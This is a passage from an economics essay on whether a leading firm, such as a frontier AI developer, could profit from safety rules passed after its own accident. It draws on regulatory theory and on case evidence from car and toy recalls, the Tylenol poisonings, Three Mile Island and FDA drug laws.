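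A standard can also favour the leader by requiring the technology it already uses. Suppose the leader records everything its AI agents do in a particular format, and a new rule makes that format compulsory. The leader pays nothing extra, but a rival that keeps equally good records in another format has to spend $30 million on conversion, with no benefit to safety. A rule that specified only what the records must contain would have spared the rival this expense.

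The American radio regulator once sheltered an established technology from a new one. In the 1930s the broadcaster RCA, whose business depended on AM radio, told the Federal Communications Commission that the new FM technology would interfere with AM stations and with television. The commission cited these fears when it restricted FM, according to *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024). Listeners waited well over a decade for the better technology, and RCA was able to profit from FM when it arrived.

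Finally, a grandfather clause may exempt products already on sale from a rule. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, work out what such an exemption could be worth in a simple market, where each unit costs 2 to make and customers buy (10 − P)/2 units at a price of P. A firm alone in this market charges 6, sells 2 units and earns 8. If ten competitors enter, the price falls to 2 and the firm earns nothing. A rule that applies only to newcomers, and costs them enough to keep them out, is therefore worth 8 to the established firm. Customers lose 12, because they lose both the money that goes to the firm and the benefit of the units they no longer buy.

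Even a weak barrier has some value. If the rule added only 1 to the newcomers' cost per unit, the established firm could keep them out by charging just under 3, and would earn about 3.5. One of Rasmusen and Zupan's real examples is the strict air pollution standards that the United States adopted for new sources in 1977, which helped existing mines of high-sulphur coal in the Midwest and East by holding back new low-sulphur mines in the West. An exemption for AI models would probably be worth less than one for mines or power stations, which can operate for decades, because developers replace their main models often.

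### Evidence from pollution, workplaces and personal data

In a 1984 study of American environmental regulation, the economist Peter Pashigian found that plants became fewer and larger in the industries the rules affected most. Rasmusen and Zupan cite his work as evidence of economies of scale in compliance, meaning that controlling pollution costs a small firm more, for its size, than a large one.

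In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) studied workplace safety and environmental rules, particularly the competitive advantages that arise when rules affect some types of firm more than others. They argue that such an advantage can more than offset a firm's compliance costs, leaving the firm and its workers better off than without the rules, which is the entrenchment gain in another setting. According to Carpenter and Moss's summary of the results, small firms and industries in the South lost more, partly because the same rules cost them more and partly because enforcement was unequal.

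Bartel and Thomas call regulation a "predatory device" and reject the idea that its effects on competition are innocent by-products. Carpenter and Moss object that legislators' intentions cannot be inferred from statistical associations. But the unequal burden matters for the second premise whether or not anyone planned it.

More recent evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement and many other functions, and the new law could make them share responsibility for what a vendor did with visitors' data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which vendors thousands of popular websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of vendors by 15%. They were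 more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Vendors belonging to Google and Facebook gained market share.

A vendor can gain market share and still lose customers if the market shrinks. One that went from 40% to 44% of a market that had shrunk by 15% would have had fewer customers than before, and would have needed about 47% to keep the same number. The overall changes had also disappeared by the end of 2018, although they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study shows that a rule can quickly favour large firms even without a licensing system, but it doesn't show that those firms earned more as a result. Because no particular accident led to the law, the study also doesn't test the first premise.

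### Does the regulator have to be captured?

Stigler (1971) analysed regulation as something that industries demand and governments supply. He wrote that it is "designed and operated primarily for its [the industry's] benefit" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese). He later advised economists to deduce a policy's purpose from who gains by it, whatever its announced goals. By this method, if a safety law strengthened the leading firm, that would be evidence that the firm had obtained the law.

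ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful private interests distort much regulation, but concludes that Stigler's pessimism is justified only in some cases. Older evidence of capture can also be weaker than it looks. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Generations of scholars have quoted his letter, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only an interested observer's prediction and no evidence of what the commission later did.

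Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, challenges Stigler's method of inference. In his model, a regulator approves new products, and all firms have the same political influence and make equally safe products. Large, old firms still get better treatment. He applies the model mainly to medicines, but it would also fit licences and permits.

The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. If it approves a dangerous product, a recall won't restore that reputation, so it treats approval as irreversible. While it waits, trials give it more information. The harm it has observed by time t is

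X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise, and σ measures how strong the noise is. Before the trials, the regulator's uncertainty about μ has a variance of s. By time t the trials have reduced it to

S(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²)

The regulator approves the product once its estimate of the danger falls below a limit. The limit is strict while the regulator is very uncertain, because further trials could still teach it a lot. As this uncertainty, S(t), falls, the limit relaxes towards a level that depends on the political benefit of approval. The regulator therefore decides faster when it starts with less uncertainty, even though it doesn't dislike uncertainty itself.

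Experience with a firm reduces that initial uncertainty. Carpenter assumes that some firms are more careful than others and gives this difference a variance of 1, so the regulator's initial variance for a newcomer's product is s + 1. The regulator learns about a firm from each of its products that it approves, and after nine approvals the added 1 has shrunk to 0.1. Suppose s and σ are both 1 and time is measured in years. The regulator then starts with a variance of 2 for the newcomer's product and 1.1 for a product from the firm with nine approvals. The newcomer has to provide about five months of trials to bring its variance down to the 1.1 at which the familiar firm started.

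Carpenter shows that a firm whose products have been more dangerous than average can still get faster approval than an unknown firm with identical trial results, provided its record isn't too bad and the review is fairly short. The familiar firm has this advantage because the regulator knows more about it.

Public pressure gives early entrants a separate advantage, because people who already have a treatment stop pressing the regulator for another. If 1,000 patients have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, a second drug that is just as good helps half of the remaining 500, or 250, and a third helps 125. The regulator has less reason to hurry each time, and the biggest drop comes between the first drug and the second. A second drug that cured 60% of the remaining patients would still help only 300, so it could wait longer for approval than the first even though it is better. The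 section on medicines covers tests of this prediction on drug data.

Delay also hurts small firms more. An established company can rely on income from its other products during a long review, while a start-up with one product may run out of money or lose its investors.

Carpenter doesn't deny that capture happens, and in his model a firm with political influence gains even more from being early. But familiarity and capture lead to different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink or vanish once researchers control for how many products each firm has submitted before. Early entrants should also do best where consumers, rather than producers, are well organised.

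The model takes the flow of applications as given, although in reality firms decide what to submit. It also assumes that the regulator remembers everything it learns about firms, but an agency could lose that knowledge when staff leave. And officials who never got past a bad first impression would not give a familiar firm the same advantage.

The model has mixed implications for a leading AI developer that has just caused an accident. Under a new licensing system, no developer would have any past approvals, so familiarity would give little advantage at first. It would grow fastest for the developer that submitted the most AI models, which would probably be one of the largest. The accident would count against the developer that caused it, but Carpenter's result on bad records means this might not cancel the advantage of familiarity.

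Callander and Li give another reason why an honest regulator might favour an established firm. In their model, a regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology and can learn about it only by asking the firms. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator allows it, so they always recommend approval when they would profit, and the regulator learns little from them. The established firm has something to lose, which makes its recommendation more believable. But it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market itself. Its chance of winning is one in two if there are two equally capable firms, and one in ten if there are ten. The more competition there would be, the less often the regulator hears a recommendation it can trust, and a regulator that cares mainly about avoiding harm ends up approving almost nothing.

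Callander and Li suggest that this could explain the restrictions on FM radio without assuming corruption. They intend their model for technologies whose effects are hard to reverse or to test on a small scale, and mention advanced AI as an example. Their model fits a decision about an entirely new kind of AI system better than a routine licence for the next version of an existing one, since a regulator could test the new version directly.

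### When a safety standard hurts the leader

Uri Ronnen reached the opposite result in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). In his model, firms choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. They prefer to offer different qualities because competition between similar products lowers prices. A minimum standard makes the low-quality firm improve its product. The leader may improve its product too, but the gap narrows, price competition increases, and the leader's profit falls while customers benefit. The model can apply to safety as long as customers can see and value it.

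A small example from a standard model of this kind of competition shows the size of the effect. There are 100 possible customers. The most each would pay for the leader's product is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each values the rival's product a quarter as much. The firms' only cost is the fixed cost of achieving a given quality. A new standard then requires the rival to make a product worth half as much as the leader's, while the leader's product stays the same.

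| Situation | Leader's price | Leader's revenue | Rival's price | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | $40.00 | $2,133 | $5.00 | $133 |
| Standard, and the rival complies | $28.57 | $1,633 | $7.14 | $204 |
| Standard, and the rival leaves | $50.00 | $2,500 | – | – |

A standard can raise or lower the leader's profit, depending on whether its rival can afford to comply. If the rival complies, the leader loses $500, or 23% of its revenue, even though the standard requires nothing new of the leader. The number of customers who buy from either firm rises from 80 to about 86. But the rival can earn only $204 under the standard. If complying costs more than that, the rival leaves, and the leader ends up $367 better off than before.

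Whether a safety rule favours the leader depends on how the fixed cost of compliance compares with what a rival could earn afterwards. The leader benefits when the cost is high or the rival is small. If safety methods are cheap to obtain, rivals can comply and stay in the market, which makes Ronnen's result more likely. Where compliance costs rise with sales, the leader gains if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the leader's own average cost, as in Salop and Scheffman's comparison.

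A strict standard for frontier AI could have both effects at once. Several of the leading developers are owned or backed by very large companies and could easily afford a licensing cost of $400 million a year. The standard might make their products more alike and so reduce the leader's profit, but the cost would exclude almost any start-up. Whether the leader gained overall would depend on whether the large rivals or the start-ups had been doing more to hold its prices down, or would have done so in later years.

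## What an accident costs the firm that causes it

The third premise, that the leading firm's gain offsets a meaningful part of its loss, depends on how much accidents cost the firms that cause them. Economists have mostly estimated that cost from share prices.

### What an event study measures

An event study compares how a firm's shares moved around a piece of news with how they would normally have moved, given what the whole market did. The researcher first uses a period before the news to estimate

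expected return = α + β × market return

where α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day of its accident, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 4.2%. The shares would have fallen by 1.2% anyway, so the abnormal return is −3%, which is a loss of $3 billion.

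Researchers can do the same calculation for the company's competitors. If their shares rise, investors probably expect customers to switch to them. If their shares fall too, investors may expect customers to distrust the whole industry, or the government to impose costly rules on it. These effects can cancel out, so an abnormal return of zero doesn't prove that an accident left competitors unaffected.

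A bigger difficulty for the third premise is that an event study estimates a firm's loss after subtracting insurance payments and any benefits investors expect, as the economic consultancy NERA points out. An entrenchment gain would be one of those benefits. In the model's main example, the firm loses $5 billion from damages and lost customers and has a 60% chance of gaining $5 billion from new rules. Its shares would lose $2 billion in value, the same as if the firm faced a $2 billion loss and no chance of a gain.

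Later news could reveal the difference. If the legislature passed the rules, the firm's 60% chance of gaining $5 billion would become a certainty, and its value would rise by $2 billion. If the legislature dropped the rules, the firm's value would fall by $3 billion. So if the leader gains from entrenchment, its shares should rise and its rivals' shares should fall when new rules become more likely. In practice, this is hard to measure, because laws often advance in small steps that investors partly expect, and the smallest rivals usually have no traded shares.

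### Car recalls

The best-known estimates come from *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), which studied recalls of cars and medicines. Its car data covered 63 recalls between 1975 and 1981. The manufacturers lost an average of 2.48% of their share value over the eleven trading days around a recall, according to a comparison in an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018). In major recalls, the loss was nearly seven times the direct cost, according to *The Rationale for Regulation* (Marcus and Bromiley, 1988). Competitors' shares also fell. If these figures are right, most of what a car maker stands to lose in a recall comes from lost sales, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and an entrenchment gain would have to be large to offset much of that loss.

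The car results have not held up well. Recalls often came close together, so a fall attributed to one recall could have been caused by another. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the data, reclassifying some of the recalls and keeping only the 29 that were well separated. The average loss shrank to 0.31%, which they could not distinguish from zero, and competitors showed no significant loss either.

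Marcus and Bromiley repeated the analysis with a somewhat different method and set of recalls. They found losses like Jarrell and Peltzman's over two days, but almost nothing remained after ten days. Most of the effect came from one company, Chrysler, which was at risk of bankruptcy in the 1970s. Stephan later examined 201 recalls of at least 250,000 cars each between 1980 and 2016 and found an average effect close to zero, although that sample excluded Chrysler.

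A loss that an event study can't detect may still be large in dollars. For a car maker worth $50 billion, 0.31% is $155 million. But these results weaken the claim that careless manufacturers' share prices fall sharply. If the loss is small, a modest gain from new rules could offset much of it.

Marcus and Bromiley also doubt that managers learn much from share prices. Ford's chief financial officer had noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a court cleared it over the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a large dividend cut. He concluded that share price movements had no bearing on decisions. A fall in the share price will not deter an executive who thinks this way, but such an executive is also unlikely to calculate how much a future safety law might raise the price. That is a problem for the fourth premise, that the leading firm foresees its gain.

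In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic uses recall records and share-price reactions to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. In his model, a recall lowers the price a firm can charge, and the price then recovers steadily until the next defect. At that share, a firm worth $100 billion would have $8.3 billion of reputation to lose, and a single recall would normally destroy only part of it.

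Investors can fear much higher costs when people have died. After Bridgestone recalled Firestone tyres linked to rollover accidents in the Ford Explorer, both companies initially lost far more market value than the recall itself cost. *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* estimates that these losses were close to the worst-case estimates of the total cost, including lawsuits and regulatory compliance.

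### The Tylenol poisonings

In autumn 1982, seven Americans died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned with cyanide. Tylenol was the country's leading pain reliever, and its maker, Johnson & Johnson, had done nothing to cause the deaths. Tylenol's market share still fell from 37% to 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) calculates that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion, after the Tylenol poisonings. That percentage is larger than Tylenol's share of the company's profits, which Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982) put at 15% to 20%. Investors may have feared for the company's other products, or stopped expecting Tylenol to grow further. Before the poisonings, executives had expected it to take more than half the market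 by 1986.

Mitchell (1989) found in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* that the loss was also much larger than the direct costs and the losses of other makers of pain relievers. Of the later poisonings he studied, which involved Tylenol and other brands, only a second Tylenol case, in 1986, led to a significant fall in share prices. Tylenol was again the leading brand by then, and he concludes that the others had much less reputation to lose. This counts against the third premise, because the firm with the most to gain from an entry barrier may also have the most to lose from an accident.

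Johnson & Johnson presented a new triple-sealed Tylenol package 43 days after the first deaths, and within a year the brand was back to 30% of the market. But Maloney (1999), in *Brand Names*, notes that the advertising needed to restore the brand cost about as much as shareholders had lost.

Meanwhile, the government required tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines. Dowdell and colleagues found that the shares of 28 other pharmaceutical companies fell mainly around the proceedings on this rule, not around the poisonings. These companies lost an average of $310 million each, or $8.68 billion in total, almost four times as much as Johnson & Johnson. *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements* (Dranove and Olsen, 1994) reports that drug-company shares had also fallen on news of dangerous side effects before Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962.

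It is unclear how much the rule that followed the accident hurt the leading firm's rivals. A loss of $310 million per company seems large compared with the likely cost of better seals. Pharmaceutical shares tend to move together, so other bad news for the industry in the same weeks could explain part of the fall. The rule also applied to Johnson & Johnson. If it had entrenched Tylenol, the brand might have ended up with more of the market than before the accident, but a year later it still had less.

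### Utility shares after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 was very expensive for General Public Utilities, which owned the plant. The company cut its dividend and, six weeks after the accident, warned shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. Four years later, the estimated cost of the cleanup was $975 million.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, compared share returns in the 60 weeks before and after the accident. The plant owner's cumulative abnormal return reached −121.6% after a year. The loss exceeds 100% because this method adds weekly percentages instead of compounding them. For example, an abnormal fall of 2.34% every week for a year adds up to about 121.6%, but compounds to a loss of 71%.

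Chen and colleagues warn that even this result may mislead, because the accident could have changed how much the owner's share price moved with the market. When they allowed for this, and for patterns in the weekly errors, the owner's abnormal loss was no longer statistically significant. Its shares had become about four times as volatile, which makes their average return hard to measure. The dividend cut and the cleanup bill are better evidence of what the accident cost.

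Other utilities may have lost value too. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 of them. According to the summary in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005), their value fell by an average of 4% over five weeks, and by 6.6% for companies with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power. Companies whose reactors came from the same builder as Three Mile Island's lost 6.9%. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no abnormal return among other utilities, with or without reactors. In Aktar's own analysis, utilities already in trouble with the nuclear regulator lost more than others, as did those with reactors near large populations, which supports the view that investors distinguished between companies.

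After the accident, the regulator tightened its safety rules and delayed certifying finished plants, and utilities cancelled several planned reactors. None of this gave General Public Utilities an advantage over its competitors. It had lost the use of an expensive plant, and the stricter rules did not help anyone who depended on nuclear power.

### Lead paint and the toy industry

The American toy industry is probably the closest historical match to the argument. Mattel and Hasbro together had about 30% of the market in the mid-2000s, while the third-largest manufacturer had less than 4%. In 2007 Mattel, the leader, recalled toys because their paint contained too much lead, which can damage a child's developing brain. Some of the paint contained 110,000 parts per million of lead, against a legal limit of 600. Another manufacturer, RC2, recalled about 1.7 million Thomas the Tank Engine trains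 and accessories for the same reason. In total, Mattel recalled about 21 million items that year, with a retail value of about $306 million. Most of them were toys with small magnets that could come loose.

Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The Act cut the limit for lead in paint to 90 parts per million and limited lead in the rest of a toy. It also required manufacturers to have an accredited outside laboratory test children's products before sale. But section 102 allowed a company to use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that this would protect consumers at least as well, and that the laboratory had safeguards against pressure from the company. In 2009 the commission approved laboratories belonging to Mattel. That year Mattel and its Fisher-Price division agreed to pay a civil penalty of $2.3 million for the lead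 paint, about 0.04% of Mattel's annual revenue.

Small manufacturers, including people who made wooden toys by hand and had never used lead paint, protested that they could not afford the tests. A testing fee is mostly a fixed cost for each design, so the cost per toy was highest for makers who sold only a few of each. The commission suspended many of the testing requirements in early 2009, though not the one for lead paint. In 2011 Congress gave businesses with no more than $1 million in annual sales lasting relief from some of the tests, for products made in quantities of up to 7,500 a year, but they still had to have paint tested by an outside laboratory.

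The first two premises fit this history quite well. The recalls helped bring about the law, and the law burdened small manufacturers more than Mattel, at least until Congress amended it. Whether Mattel gained enough to offset its loss is much less clear.

Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009) measured how customers reacted to toy recalls in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. They used purchases of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007, and focused on the last three months of each year because about half of all sales came at Christmas. When a manufacturer had recalled one type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower. But manufacturers with no recalls also sold about 25% less than in 2005. A general fall in spending is an unlikely explanation, because video game sales grew strongly in 2007 and book sales held steady.

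Mattel's sales of toy figures based on the cartoon character Dora the Explorer fell by 53%, and its sales of Sesame Street figures fell by 52%, but its other Dora toys sold slightly better than before. Across all its toys for young children, Mattel's Christmas sales fell by 17% after adjustment for sales earlier in the year. If its competitors' sales fell by 25%, Mattel's sales rose by about 11% relative to theirs. Mattel had the most publicised recalls, but it seems to have lost a smaller proportion of its sales than companies that had recalled nothing.

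Freedman and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers may have spent money rebuilding their reputations or promoted their unaffected toys. Many parents may also not have known that Mattel owned Fisher-Price. Mattel's relative advantage that Christmas was not an entrenchment gain, because none of this required a new law and most of it happened before Congress passed one. The episode still shows how little an innocent competitor may profit when the leader has an accident.

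The evidence from share prices is less consistent. NERA found no statistically significant fall in Mattel's shares after any of its recall announcements. After the first, on 1 August, the shares fell by about 2%, which reduced Mattel's market value by $182 million. That is more than five times the retail value of the toys recalled that day, but within the normal daily range for the shares. NERA calls the economic effect on Mattel negligible, although its method could easily have missed a loss of this size. Freedman and colleagues found a significant cumulative loss after Mattel's largest recall, on 14 August.

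The longer trend looks worse for Mattel. From 22 May to the end of 2007, an index of toy companies that had recalls that year fell by 25.6%, while an index of those without recalls fell by 7.6%. If recalls caused the whole difference, and Mattel's shares did as badly as the first index, the company lost roughly $1.6 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because the decline began three weeks before RC2's first recall. Freedman and colleagues attribute the fall to a gradual loss of confidence in the industry, but could not tell whether investors were worried about demand or the cost of new rules.

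A rough calculation suggests that the law was worth much less than this to Mattel. American toy sales came to $21.3 billion in 2005. If the law closed small manufacturers with 1% of the market, and a fifth of their customers turned to Mattel, those customers would spend about $43 million a year on its toys. If half of that reached Mattel and 15% of its revenue was profit, Mattel would earn an extra $3 million a year, or $32 million over ten years. Mattel could have gained more from higher prices, but makers of hand-carved toys had probably done little to keep its prices down, and Hasbro could afford the tests as easily as Mattel.

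On these assumptions, Mattel came out ahead only if the recalls cost it almost nothing, which is hard to believe because sales of its affected toys had halved. More likely, the law gave Mattel an advantage over very small competitors that made up for a small part of its loss. The premise might have held if the law had driven out a company the size of Hasbro.

Nothing in the sequence of events suggests that Mattel took less care because it expected to benefit. It would have had to foresee, before the recalls, that Congress would require outside testing and then let large companies test their own products. A more believable explanation for the lead paint is that a manufacturer could expect to pay for little of the damage, with or without a new law. Parents can't detect lead without a test, and the harm appears years later, when it is hard to trace to a particular toy. Documents showing that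 executives considered future testing rules when they set the safety budget would be evidence for the argument, but none appear to have come to light.

### When the loss is small

The toy case suggests that an accident costs the leader less than usual when customers blame the whole industry. Almost every large toy manufacturer produced in China, so parents had reason to suspect all of them. If parents had blamed only Mattel, its competitors would have taken its customers. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident harmed other American chemical companies more after a major crisis in the industry than before it, and that this harm decreased once the companies set up a body to regulate themselves.

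Shared blame can still be expensive for the leader if customers stop buying altogether. It helps the leader most when people still need the product or the distrust soon fades. In 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Shares in other chemical companies fell at first, but later gains completely offset these losses, according to Kalra, Henderson and Raines in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*.

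The leader also loses less when customers cannot easily switch. In a poll in October 2007, 45% of American adults said they would avoid toys from China. But toys made elsewhere accounted for less than 5% of toy sales for young children, and their share did not rise that year. Customers of an electric utility usually have even less choice. A business that has built its software around one developer's AI model can switch, but it may have to rewrite and retest much of that software first. But a company can keep its customers and still face ruin from the cost of repairing the damage, as General Public Utilities did.

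Finally, lost sales are a weak deterrent when the victims are not customers. The gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people who lived near the plant, and few of them could have punished Union Carbide by buying from someone else. What the company paid them depended on the law, and in 1989 it settled with the Indian government for $470 million. A firm in this position may lose almost no reputation with its customers. If the firm in the model's main example had no reputation at stake, the expected gain from new rules would reduce its net stake from $2 billion to $1 billion and raise its chance of an accident from 2.5% to 10%.

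## Drug disasters and the approval of medicines

The licensing law in the first invented example is closer to the regulation of medicines than to that of toys. Twice in the twentieth century, a drug disaster led the United States to pass a law tightening what companies must show a regulator before they sell a new medicine. Economists have since measured how the rules affected large and small companies, and how investors reacted while the second law was still uncertain.

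### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally sold as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because the law didn't require it. Massengill made 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Patients drank about six gallons, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

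The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, recovered nearly all the rest. It could do this only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law.

A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. In 1938, Congress passed a new law that required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

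The second disaster began in West Germany, where Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in the late 1950s. Distillers sold it in Britain. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities, such as shortened or missing limbs, in more than 10,000 babies, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, considered the safety evidence inadequate and never approved it. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision, and Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to 17 births of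 deformed babies in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought medicines cost too much and their advertising misled people. His bill was losing momentum until July 1962, when he told the press about thalidomide. He then added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously that October. The new law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, required companies to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked, in addition to proving it was safe. Companies also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond.

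Both laws support the first premise, that an accident makes new rules more likely. Each disaster got a stalled bill passed and changed its contents. Ballentine describes the 1938 law's section on new drugs as an addition meant to prevent another such tragedy, and Kefauver's bill had been mostly about prices and advertising before thalidomide. The United States had largely escaped thalidomide's harm, but Grabowski notes in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* that it tightened its rules more than Britain, France or West Germany did in the early 1960s.

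But the disasters don't explain all of the burden that followed. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman gives the lengths of several applications that the drug company Parke-Davis sent to the FDA. One in 1938 had 27 pages, one in 1958 had 430, one for a contraceptive in 1962 had 12,370, and one for an anaesthetic in 1968 had about 72,000. The biggest proportional jump came between 1958 and 1962, before the new requirements took effect in February 1963. Perhaps the FDA was already demanding more, or perhaps a drug for healthy women needed unusually thorough evidence.

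None of the companies responsible for these disasters led the American market. Massengill and Richardson-Merrell were not among the industry's dominant firms, and Grünenthal relied on licensees abroad. Smith, Kline and French, a larger American company, turned thalidomide down in the 1950s because its own tests showed that the drug didn't put animals to sleep, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. Any advantage the laws later gave the biggest research companies therefore went to firms that had not caused the harm. The history of medicines can show whether prior approval entrenches large companies, but it offers no example of a leading firm profiting from its own disaster.

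### Fewer new drugs

In the decade after the 1962 law, the FDA approved an average of 15.7 new drugs a year, down from 46.2 before it, according to Tantibanchachai. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of the fall the law caused. He modelled the supply of new drugs as a response to growth in demand and found that the relationship changed after 1962. Companies introduced fewer than half as many new chemical compounds as before.

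Peltzman's estimates imply that most of the missing drugs would have worked, so the fall in new drugs didn't come mainly from keeping useless ones off the market. He reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work, so its market share should shrink after the first few years. He looked for this pattern in sales data and also used medical experts' ratings. He concluded that at most about 10% of new drugs had been ineffective before 1962, and that the proportion was roughly the same afterwards.

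Peltzman estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them. He estimated that they lost another $50 million because the higher cost of entering the market reduced competition and raised the price of existing drugs. He thought Congress should repeal the law.

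The $50 million matters most for the argument about entrenchment, because higher prices for existing drugs benefit the companies that already sell them. A company with a tenth of the market might have received about $5 million a year, before subtracting the extra cost of testing its own new drugs and the lost profit on drugs it no longer developed.

The FDA rejected Peltzman's conclusions. Its officials pointed out that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and had also happened in Britain, France and West Germany. They thought researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Grabowski doubts that the foreign figures prove this, because those countries had tightened their own rules, and because many drugs sold there came from American companies or depended on American sales to be profitable. Britain didn't formally require proof of effectiveness until 1971, so he and two colleagues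 compared how many new drugs Britain and the United States got for their research spending. He concludes from this and other studies that regulation was one of the main causes of the decline.

The FDA also maintained that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant since the mid-1950s. Grabowski reproduces four counts of important drugs that FDA officials made between 1971 and 1974, which range from 4 to 21 for 1959. From 1955–1962 to 1963–1970, the yearly average falls by 37% in one count and by only 3% in another. Sales figures give the FDA's claim less support. The average new drug accounted for about 0.1% of all prescriptions both before and after the law, but that share would be expected to rise if only unimportant drugs had disappeared.

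The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, still describes the law as a worse disaster than thalidomide. The second premise doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute, because a law could save many lives and also protect established companies, or do neither.

One of Seidman's examples shows how a regulator can protect existing firms without any sympathy for industry. FDA staff told him that a single official had been able to block new heart drugs. This official distrusted everything the companies told him and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, so the makers of existing ones had no new competitors in those years.

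Officials also risked little by rejecting a drug. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved but, as far as he could find, none on its failure to approve one. An accident can therefore keep protecting established products long after the law passes, because officials learn from it that approving a harmful drug is more dangerous to their careers than rejecting a good one.

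### Large companies, small companies and early drugs

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, examined whether the FDA's rules affected large and small companies equally. He measured size by research spending and used productivity trends in the United Kingdom to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. If, for example, research productivity had fallen by 60% in the United States and by 20% in Britain, he would have attributed the difference to the FDA.

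The rules devastated research productivity at smaller American companies. At the largest companies it fell only moderately, and they gained sales because they faced less competition. Thomas concludes that these extra sales more than made up for the lost productivity, so the largest companies "apparently benefited" from regulation. His conclusion supports more than the second premise, because if he is right, the largest companies were better off with the rules than without them, like the leader in the invented licensing example.

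British research is an imperfect comparison, because British companies also wanted to sell drugs in America and had to meet the FDA's requirements to do so. This would make the estimated effect of the rules too small, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between big and small American companies. Fixed costs and long waits, which are harder on small companies, are a more likely explanation. According to the foreword to Grabowski's book, new chemical drugs that the FDA approved in 1975 took an average of more than eight years to go from the filing of a plan for human tests to approval.

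Prior approval may also favour whichever drug comes first, as Carpenter's 2004 model predicts. Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested this with 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. They ranked the drugs in each market by order of entry and found that later drugs waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months. On a logarithmic scale, the step from first drug to second is as large as the step from second to fourth.

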